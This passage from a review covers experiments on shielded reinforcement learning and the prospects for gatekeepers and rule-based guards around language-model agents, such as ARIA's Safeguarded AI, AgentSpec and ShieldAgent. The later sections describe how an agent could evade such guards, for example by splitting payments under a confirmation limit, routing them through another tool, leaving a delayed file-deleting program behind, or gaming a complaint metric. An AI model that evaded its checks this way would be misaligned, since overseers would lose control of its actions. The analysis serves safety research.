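Könighofer and colleagues tested how shielding affects performance with a drone that delivers packages while a second drone tries to collide with it. The agent earned a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each safety violation and a small penalty for each step. It learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and the results are averages over five runs. The shielded agent never violated the safety requirement and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, so in this experiment the shield affected learning speed much more than final reward.

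Their second experiment replaced the other drone with wind and compared three risk thresholds over a horizon of 20 steps. As expected, lower thresholds led to fewer violations.

| Shield | Route the agent learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, with a relatively high risk of collision | Lower than with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 |
| Threshold 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | Highest |
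| Threshold 0 | Longest, around the building | Lower than with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 |

Nothing blocked the unshielded agent from taking the same route as the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, so its lower reward came from incomplete learning. The zero-risk shield blocked the passage between the buildings because the wind made it risky, and the agent had to take a detour. More training would not have recovered the reward lost on that detour.

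### The MiniGridSafe experiments

Pranger and Könighofer ran two similar comparisons for their June 2026 release of TempestPy and MiniGridSafe, again with PPO and five runs per setting. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles near lava and has a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into the lava.

In one experiment, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the agent a minimum distance from the lava. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and committed few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. This is possible because an agent that falls in on one attempt out of ten and otherwise reaches the goal still averages a reward of 0.8.

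In the second experiment, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by another actor. The shield used a threshold of zero and was designed for the worst possible moves by that actor. With the shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the other actor, so it kept getting caught and its reward stayed low.

Both this task and the one with the two drones combine a simple goal with a difficult opponent, and the shield handles avoiding the opponent. The measured benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the unshielded agent can learn to do this in the time allowed. This result looks stronger because the unshielded agent eventually caught up in the task with the two drones.

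### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their original shields in four domains. In the grid worlds and the driving task, shielded agents tended to learn faster than unshielded ones, although most shield settings on the larger grid led to a suboptimal path. In the water tank, both Q-learning and SARSA found an optimal policy with and without a shield, but much sooner with one.

*Seaquest* was the exception. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any divers. The agent satisfied both requirements but performed about the same as it did without a shield.

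In the grid worlds, the agent may have learned faster partly because the extra updates after each replaced action let it learn more from each step. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of avoiding accidents.

Jansen and colleagues tested probabilistic shields in *Pac-Man* and in a warehouse where forklifts collect packages. Their results table covers 300 training episodes. In the warehouse, they shielded only the crossings closest to the exit, where all the forklifts have to pass.

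| Task | Score without a shield | Score with a shield | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pac-Man*, 9 × 7, 1 ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| *Pac-Man*, 17 × 6, 2 ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| *Pac-Man*, 17 × 10, 3 ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| *Pac-Man*, 27 × 25, 4 ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |
| Warehouse, 2 crossings shielded | −186 | −28 | 16% | 31% |
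| Warehouse, 8 crossings shielded | −186 | 420 | 16% | 71% |

Much of the improvement comes from the bonus for winning and the penalty for losing. In *Pac-Man*, a win earns 500 points and being caught loses 500. In the smallest maze, raising the share of wins from 4% to 84% therefore adds 800 points per game, out of a total improvement of 895. The warehouse uses the same bonus and penalty, which account for 550 of the 606 points gained by shielding eight crossings.

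In the largest maze, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agent won, so both received the penalty for being caught. The shielded agent still scored 469 points more because it survived longer and collected more dots.

The unshielded agent in Jansen and colleagues' experiment was a weak baseline. It received only three facts about the maze: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The paper describes such agents as basic reflex controllers. The shield looked ten steps ahead, so the comparison partly measures the value of planning ahead. An agent that could see the whole maze might have benefited less from the shield.

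### A narrow safe route

The clearest evidence that shielding can slow learning comes from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. PPO with their 2025 risk-budget shield learned more slowly than unshielded PPO in every environment they tested. The difference was slight in most, but large in two versions of a bridge-crossing task.

The agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid with lava and earns 1 for reaching the other side. Each move has a 4% chance of going in a different direction, and the probability of falling into the lava must be at most 1%. The fastest route goes straight up, and unshielded PPO found it immediately. The shield blocked this dangerous shortcut without providing a safe alternative, so the shielded agent had to find a bridge in one version and a way around the lava in the other.

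Part of the delay could come from dividing a risk budget, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues expected might slow learning. But the other environments also required dividing a budget and showed only a small delay, which suggests that the narrow route was the main cause in the bridge tasks. An ordinary pre-shield, which has no budget to divide, would be a useful comparison.

The shielded agent eventually reached a return of 1, or almost 1, in both bridge tasks and in two grid worlds with bombs. The maximum is 1, so the final loss in return from shielding was close to zero. However, the return does not reflect the length of the route, because the reward for reaching the goal is the same after 30 steps as after 300. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, as in the second MiniGridSafe task, a 30-step detour would reduce the return by 0.3.

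The media-streaming task shows a loss that no shield could avoid. The agent fills a data buffer and loses 1 whenever the buffer is empty. At each step, the fast setting adds a packet with probability 0.9, the slow setting adds one with probability 0.1, and a packet leaves with probability 0.7. The requirement allows only a 0.1% chance that the agent uses the fast setting in more than 20 of 40 steps.

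An agent that uses all 20 fast steps allowed by the requirement receives about 20 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 20 packets, but about 28 would leave if the buffer never ran empty. Without the requirement, it could receive about 36. The shielded agent improved during training, but its return remained below zero. Comparing it with an agent that always uses the fast setting would show how much the requirement reduces return, rather than a flaw in the shield.

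Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also compared the shield with two methods that constrain expected cost, constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian version of PPO. Both seemed to learn the safety constraint, but neither earned high rewards in every task, and the shielded agent did significantly better overall. This comparison better shows how shielding affects task performance, because all three methods aim to be safe. However, only the shield received a model of the environment's safety dynamics.

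### An opponent that never attacks

An absolute shield can also lose reward by guarding against an attack that never comes. Suppose a delivery drone needs four steps to fly through a gap, and another drone is hovering three steps from the gap. If the other drone might be hostile, the shield has to keep the delivery drone out of the gap for as long as the other one stays there. The delivery drone takes a detour on every flight, even if the other drone never moves. Training doesn't help, because the shield doesn't learn from the other drone's behaviour.

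An engineer who knows how the other drone behaves can use a probabilistic model to permit the shorter route, but the guarantee then depends on the drone continuing to behave that way.

The second MiniGridSafe task contains a mild version of this problem. The other actor follows a fixed patrol route, but the shield allows for the worst moves it could make. The agent still learned quickly, so the shield left it enough room to reach the goal. Pranger and Könighofer didn't compare this shield with one based on the actual patrol route, which might have allowed a shorter path.

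### Lost exploration

Könighofer and colleagues point out that unsafe states can contain useful information. An agent that experiences some collisions may learn general patterns about walls and distances that help it find good routes elsewhere. A shielded agent has to infer these patterns from safe experience alone.

The published experiments don't show how large this effect is. To measure it, researchers could give two agents the same shield but let one practise first without it in a simulator. If that agent then learned a better policy behind the shield, the difference would come from its experience of unsafe states. Researchers could also test the agents in a changed environment, because an agent with narrow experience may adapt more slowly.

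An uncertain model can reduce task performance further. In Brorholt's experiments, agents could generally explore more freely with a shield based on the true model than with the more cautious shield based on a learned model.

### How far the evidence goes

These experiments support the claim that a shield often helps an agent learn faster when accidents are frequent, rewards are rare and the safety model is accurate. They don't justify a general estimate of how much reward an agent loses by using a shield.

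One reason is that the researchers who proposed each method also chose its tests, most of which are games or grid worlds with a clear hazard. A shield has an advantage in such tasks, particularly when an accident ends the episode. The researchers also reported unfavourable results, including the unchanged performance in *Seaquest*, the slow learning in the bridge tasks and the maze that no agent completed. But readers can't judge how often a method would help in practice from tasks designed to show how it works.

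The comparisons also give the shielded agent extra knowledge. Its shield is built from an analysis of the environment, while the unshielded agent usually starts with no such knowledge. A fairer test would let the unshielded agent use the same safety model, for example to practise before training begins. The remaining difference would then show the benefit of blocking actions alone.

Many reward curves include a penalty for accidents, so they mix safety with task performance. That works for comparing returns, but it doesn't show whether the shielded agent completes more tasks. Brorholt's reward plots leave out the safety penalty, which makes the trade-off easier to see. Ideally, a study would report completed tasks, time per task and accidents separately.

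Experiments also often use few runs. If a training method fails completely in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five runs will show no failures. Könighofer and colleagues also used the default settings of their learning algorithm, so better settings might narrow or widen the difference between the agents.

For small tasks, researchers can often calculate the best policies exactly. They could then report directly how much performance is lost to the safety requirement and how much to the shield, instead of inferring both from learning curves. They could also repeat the calculation with coarser models to see how quickly the loss grows.

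### From simulation to physical systems

All the experiments described here took place in simulation. Könighofer and colleagues write that researchers first applied shielded reinforcement learning to computer games and only recently to robotics and autonomous driving. They call these applications first steps towards solving real-world problems. Simulated results don't necessarily hold for robots, where both the benefits and the drawbacks of a shield may be larger.

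A real crash can interrupt training for much longer than a simulated one. Suppose a drone makes ten decisions per second and needs 120,000 steps of training, which takes about 3.3 hours. If each crash requires an hour of repairs, four crashes take longer than the training. A shield that prevents these crashes could save time even if the agent needed twice as many steps.

A physical system needs safety margins for sensor errors, delays and worn brakes. If these margins close a narrow passage, a robot has to take a detour every time, however well it has learned its task. An experiment in which the simulator and the safety model match exactly can't measure this loss of performance.

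## Could a synthesised gatekeeper guard a general AI agent?

To guard a general AI agent the way a shield guards a drone, a gatekeeper would need a model of everything the agent can affect, and nobody has such a model. Some researchers hope to build large parts of one with AI's help. Existing guards for language-model agents work without one. They enforce rules on individual actions but don't prove that the permitted actions are safe.

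In a language-model agent, a program trained on text chooses actions such as running a command, sending an email or paying a bill, and ordinary software called a tool carries them out. A guard can check each tool call before it runs, as a post-shield checks a steering command. But it can't look the action up in a table, because there are roughly 10¹⁹⁸ possible 100-character commands. It also can't predict what an email will do without some idea of how the reader will react.

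### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if three components together produce a quantitative guarantee of its safety. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model.

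Their position paper argues that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful system. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, for example, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Each component has a counterpart in a shield:

| Shield | Guaranteed safe AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety model | World model | The world model has to cover all relevant future effects, including those on people |
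| Safety property | Safety specification | The specification may also limit probabilities or refer to what would have happened otherwise |
| Synthesis algorithm | Verifier | The algorithm computes every permitted action, while the verifier checks a given system or output |
| Fallback or backup policy | Backup system | Much the same |

The guarantee can be a proof that no violation occurs or an upper limit on the probability of one. The definition also allows an estimate that becomes correct only with unlimited computation, which gives little information about the error at any finite time.

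Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide. A neural network that simulates the world but can't be inspected is near the bottom. Causal models audited by human experts rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physics rank higher still. One system can combine several kinds, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of its users.

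### Checking proofs instead of solving games

The verifier can require a proof certificate instead of solving a game over all states. A certificate records an argument in a form that a simple program can check. Finding a proof may be very hard, but according to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. An untrusted AI system can do the search, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

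The drawback is that the verifier must also reject safe actions when the search doesn't find a proof of their safety in time. A shield computed from a safety game, by contrast, blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under its model.

If a gatekeeper checks one action at a time, the certificate must also prove that a safe continuation will remain after each action, for instance through a backup policy. As with the car on the short road, proving that an action causes no harm in the next step isn't enough.

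### What ARIA meant by a gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme to pursue this approach. Its first director, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, described a gatekeeper as an AI whose job is to understand the real-world consequences of another AI agent and keep that agent within agreed limits for a particular application. He planned three components, each adapted from a general-purpose AI model:

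- One would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with the safety specification.
- Another would search for proofs that limit the probability of a violation.
- The third would train a neural network for the task in a way that makes the network easier to verify.

The gatekeeper would consist largely of AI, but people would audit the world model, and a formally verified program would check the proofs. If the main policy failed verification, a backup policy with stronger guarantees would take over.

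Dalrymple lists probabilistic shielding as a possible training method. The verifier would remove unacceptable actions from the practice runs, so that training wouldn't spend time on them. He also proposes checking at run time whether the real environment still matches the model, much like the monitor in Fulton and Platzer's work.

The first demonstrations were to be in narrow fields such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. Even there, the thesis accepted a weaker standard than a shield's, allowing estimates that converge on the correct value only as computation grows without limit, provided the method also searched for worst cases.

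### How the programme stands in late 2026

ARIA has since given up much of this plan. In November 2025, it cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part, which would have adapted the AI models. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably gain many of the required abilities without the programme's help.

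ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for AI that controls physical systems. The call was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely.

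The programme, due to end in late 2027, now focuses on tools for formal modelling and proof, and on cybersecurity. By late 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. A further call opened on 4 September 2026, with a first cut-off on 31 October. The teams it funds are to build software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, and ARIA will have a separate team attack each system.

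Much of the earlier work was foundational. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which are intended to produce a common definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams worked on applications. Researchers on one applications project interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This work could contribute to a gatekeeper, but none of ARIA's accounts describes a finished one that guards a general agent.

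### Rules that run before a tool call

Guards for language-model agents take a more direct route. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language in which users write rules for an agent. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. In plain words, a rule for an agent that manages a bank account might be:

```
when   the agent is about to transfer money
if     the amount is above £500
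then   ask the user to confirm
```

If the agent proposes a transfer of £800, the guard detects the trigger before the payment tool runs, checks that the condition is true and waits for the user's answer. It allows a transfer of £300 without asking the user. A rule can instead make the agent re-examine its conduct, which helps only if the agent's judgement is sound. *AgentSpec* applies such rules to agents that run code, embodied agents such as robots, and self-driving vehicles.

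The user chose the £500 limit in the bank rule. No part of the rule is synthesised from a model of the environment, and no algorithm has shown that smaller transfers are harmless. The guard can ensure only that the check takes place, provided it reads the amount correctly and the agent has no other way to pay.

*ShieldAgent* (2025) checks actions against safety policies. It represents the policies as groups of rules called action rule circuits. The rules contain predicates, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "the user has agreed to share this address". To check an action, the guard does the following:

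1. It puts the relevant predicates and rules into a query.
2. It retrieves similar checks that succeeded in the past and uses them as examples.
3. It writes a step-by-step plan for the new check.
4. It follows the plan, using various tools, to decide which predicates are true.

An auditor can read the rules, but the result also depends on whether the guard judges the predicates correctly. If a check involves five predicates and the guard judges each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it makes at least one mistake in about 10% of checks. Despite its name, ShieldAgent doesn't compute a winning region or prove that an agent can stay safe after a permitted action.

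Its benchmark contains 3,110 cases, annotated with each violation and the policies involved. It is useful for comparing guards, but a high score is only statistical evidence. Even a guard that judged every case correctly could, at 95% confidence, have an error rate of up to about 0.1% on similar cases. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, that could mean one error a day. An attacker looking for the guard's weaknesses may also produce cases quite unlike those in the benchmark.

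### Can anyone model people and open networks?

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI would replace this kind of testing with a world model, but critics doubt that an adequate one is possible. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proponent's defence of the approach, one commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes every way a person might really react. The discussion also includes the charge that it is "risible" to claim such approximations are feasible without being vacuous.

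Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people through nondeterminism. The model would allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe under all of them. These modelled people play the same role as the environment player in a safety game, and the approach has the same weakness. Some reader might panic at almost any email, so if the model allowed every reaction, the gatekeeper would block almost every email. To permit useful emails, the engineer has to exclude some reactions, and a real person may then react in one of the excluded ways.

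The difficulty depends on the requirement. Suppose an agent may browse the internet but must never upload files from a certain folder. The engineer can model outside servers as able to return any data, because the requirement concerns only what leaves the user's computer. But if the agent must never cause damage on those servers, the engineer needs to know how the servers respond, and their owners may not disclose that.

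Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the general objection that the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable.
- An AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself show that accurate prediction is possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly.

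The first reply is right, but the resulting guarantee may be too weak to use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof over n steps then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is only 37% after 1,000 steps. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in a million.

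The second reply is weaker than it seems, because an AI system may predict people well using a network that nobody can inspect. Auditors would then have no model they can read, and a verifier would have none it can use in calculations. An agent can also do serious damage by accident, without predicting anything accurately. The third reply is a good reason to write assumptions down, but those assumptions may still be false.

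Learning the world model from data would save people from writing it by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that programs can also analyse formally, and cites research in which a simplified model's error can be measured. But Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys how errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can lead to unsafe decisions, and concludes that a model's predictive accuracy doesn't establish its safety. A shield that uses a learned model also has the statistical limits of any shield built from data.

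The guarantee holds relative to the model, and run-time monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. The critic who calls the modelling claims "risible" therefore seems mistaken in arguing that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The main difficulty is that the warning may come too late, as with the car whose brakes turn out to be weak.

### Harm that resists definition

An ordinary shield can enforce the wrong requirement, and the right requirement is harder to specify for a general agent. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

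An engineer can substitute something measurable for harm itself, such as the number of complaints. But a capable agent optimising against this measure may reduce complaints without reducing harm, for instance by making it difficult to complain. The better the agent is at planning, the more accurate the specification has to be.

Dalrymple's programme thesis suggests limiting the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway, but it also leaves out harmful omissions. For example, an air traffic system that fails to warn two aircraft of an impending collision would satisfy the requirement, since they would also have collided if the system had done nothing.

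Proponents reply that engineers can often choose a stricter condition that is sufficient for safety, or define safety for the whole system even when they can't define it for each part. For example, "the car doesn't hit anyone" is easier to formalise than "the camera recognises every pedestrian". Proponents also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates differ, though people would still have to decide which candidate matches what they want.

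### Harm spread over many actions

Some harmful plans consist entirely of harmless-looking steps. Under the bank rule above, an agent can move £4,900 out of the account without asking the user by making ten transfers of £490. An engineer who anticipates this can add a rule about the daily total, which works like the safety automaton that counts a robot's steps on a bomb. The agent might still get around that rule by spreading payments over several days or buying gift cards with a different tool.

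Proponents have a partial answer, because a world model lets the specification refer to outcomes over a whole run instead of single inputs and outputs. If the model included every tool, it would add up the agent's payments regardless of which tool made them. If several agents each made a few payments, the model would also have to combine their actions, which raises the scaling problem of joint shields.

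Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This makes the proof easier because it covers fewer steps, but the proof leaves out harm that appears after that period. An agent that installs a program on Monday that deletes files on Friday would pass a three-day check, unless the specification also restricted what the agent may leave behind.

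### Narrow domains and verified containers

The most convincing reply to all these objections is to narrow the claim. Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already know the workings of, that aren't too sensitive to their starting conditions, and that have an existing controller for comparison. An electricity grid may qualify, but a conversation doesn't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise notes that a guarantee may cover only some modules of a system.

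The commenter who asked about psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work would remain under such a restriction. Dalrymple's thesis gives a target rather than an estimate. Dalrymple assumed that countries and companies might agree to use powerful AI only with quantitative guarantees if this yielded more than 5% of unrestricted AI's potential value along the way and the effort took less than 15 years. ARIA later changed course, which suggests that this agreement was at least as hard to obtain as the technology.

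Software is a promising narrow domain because its rules are written down. Ammann cites an earlier project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by a team of testers, including on a manned helicopter. But Ammann concedes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, which remain hard to get right for a real system.

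ARIA's eight new projects include work on containing AI agents, which is probably the closest the programme now comes to a gatekeeper. A container with a proof could ensure, for example, that an agent connects to the network only through one approved channel. Like an absolute shield's guarantee, this one would hold whatever the agent tried to do, as long as the hardware and software matched the model used in the proof. The container wouldn't need a model of human psychology, but it also couldn't distinguish a helpful reply from a fraudulent one sent through the approved channel.
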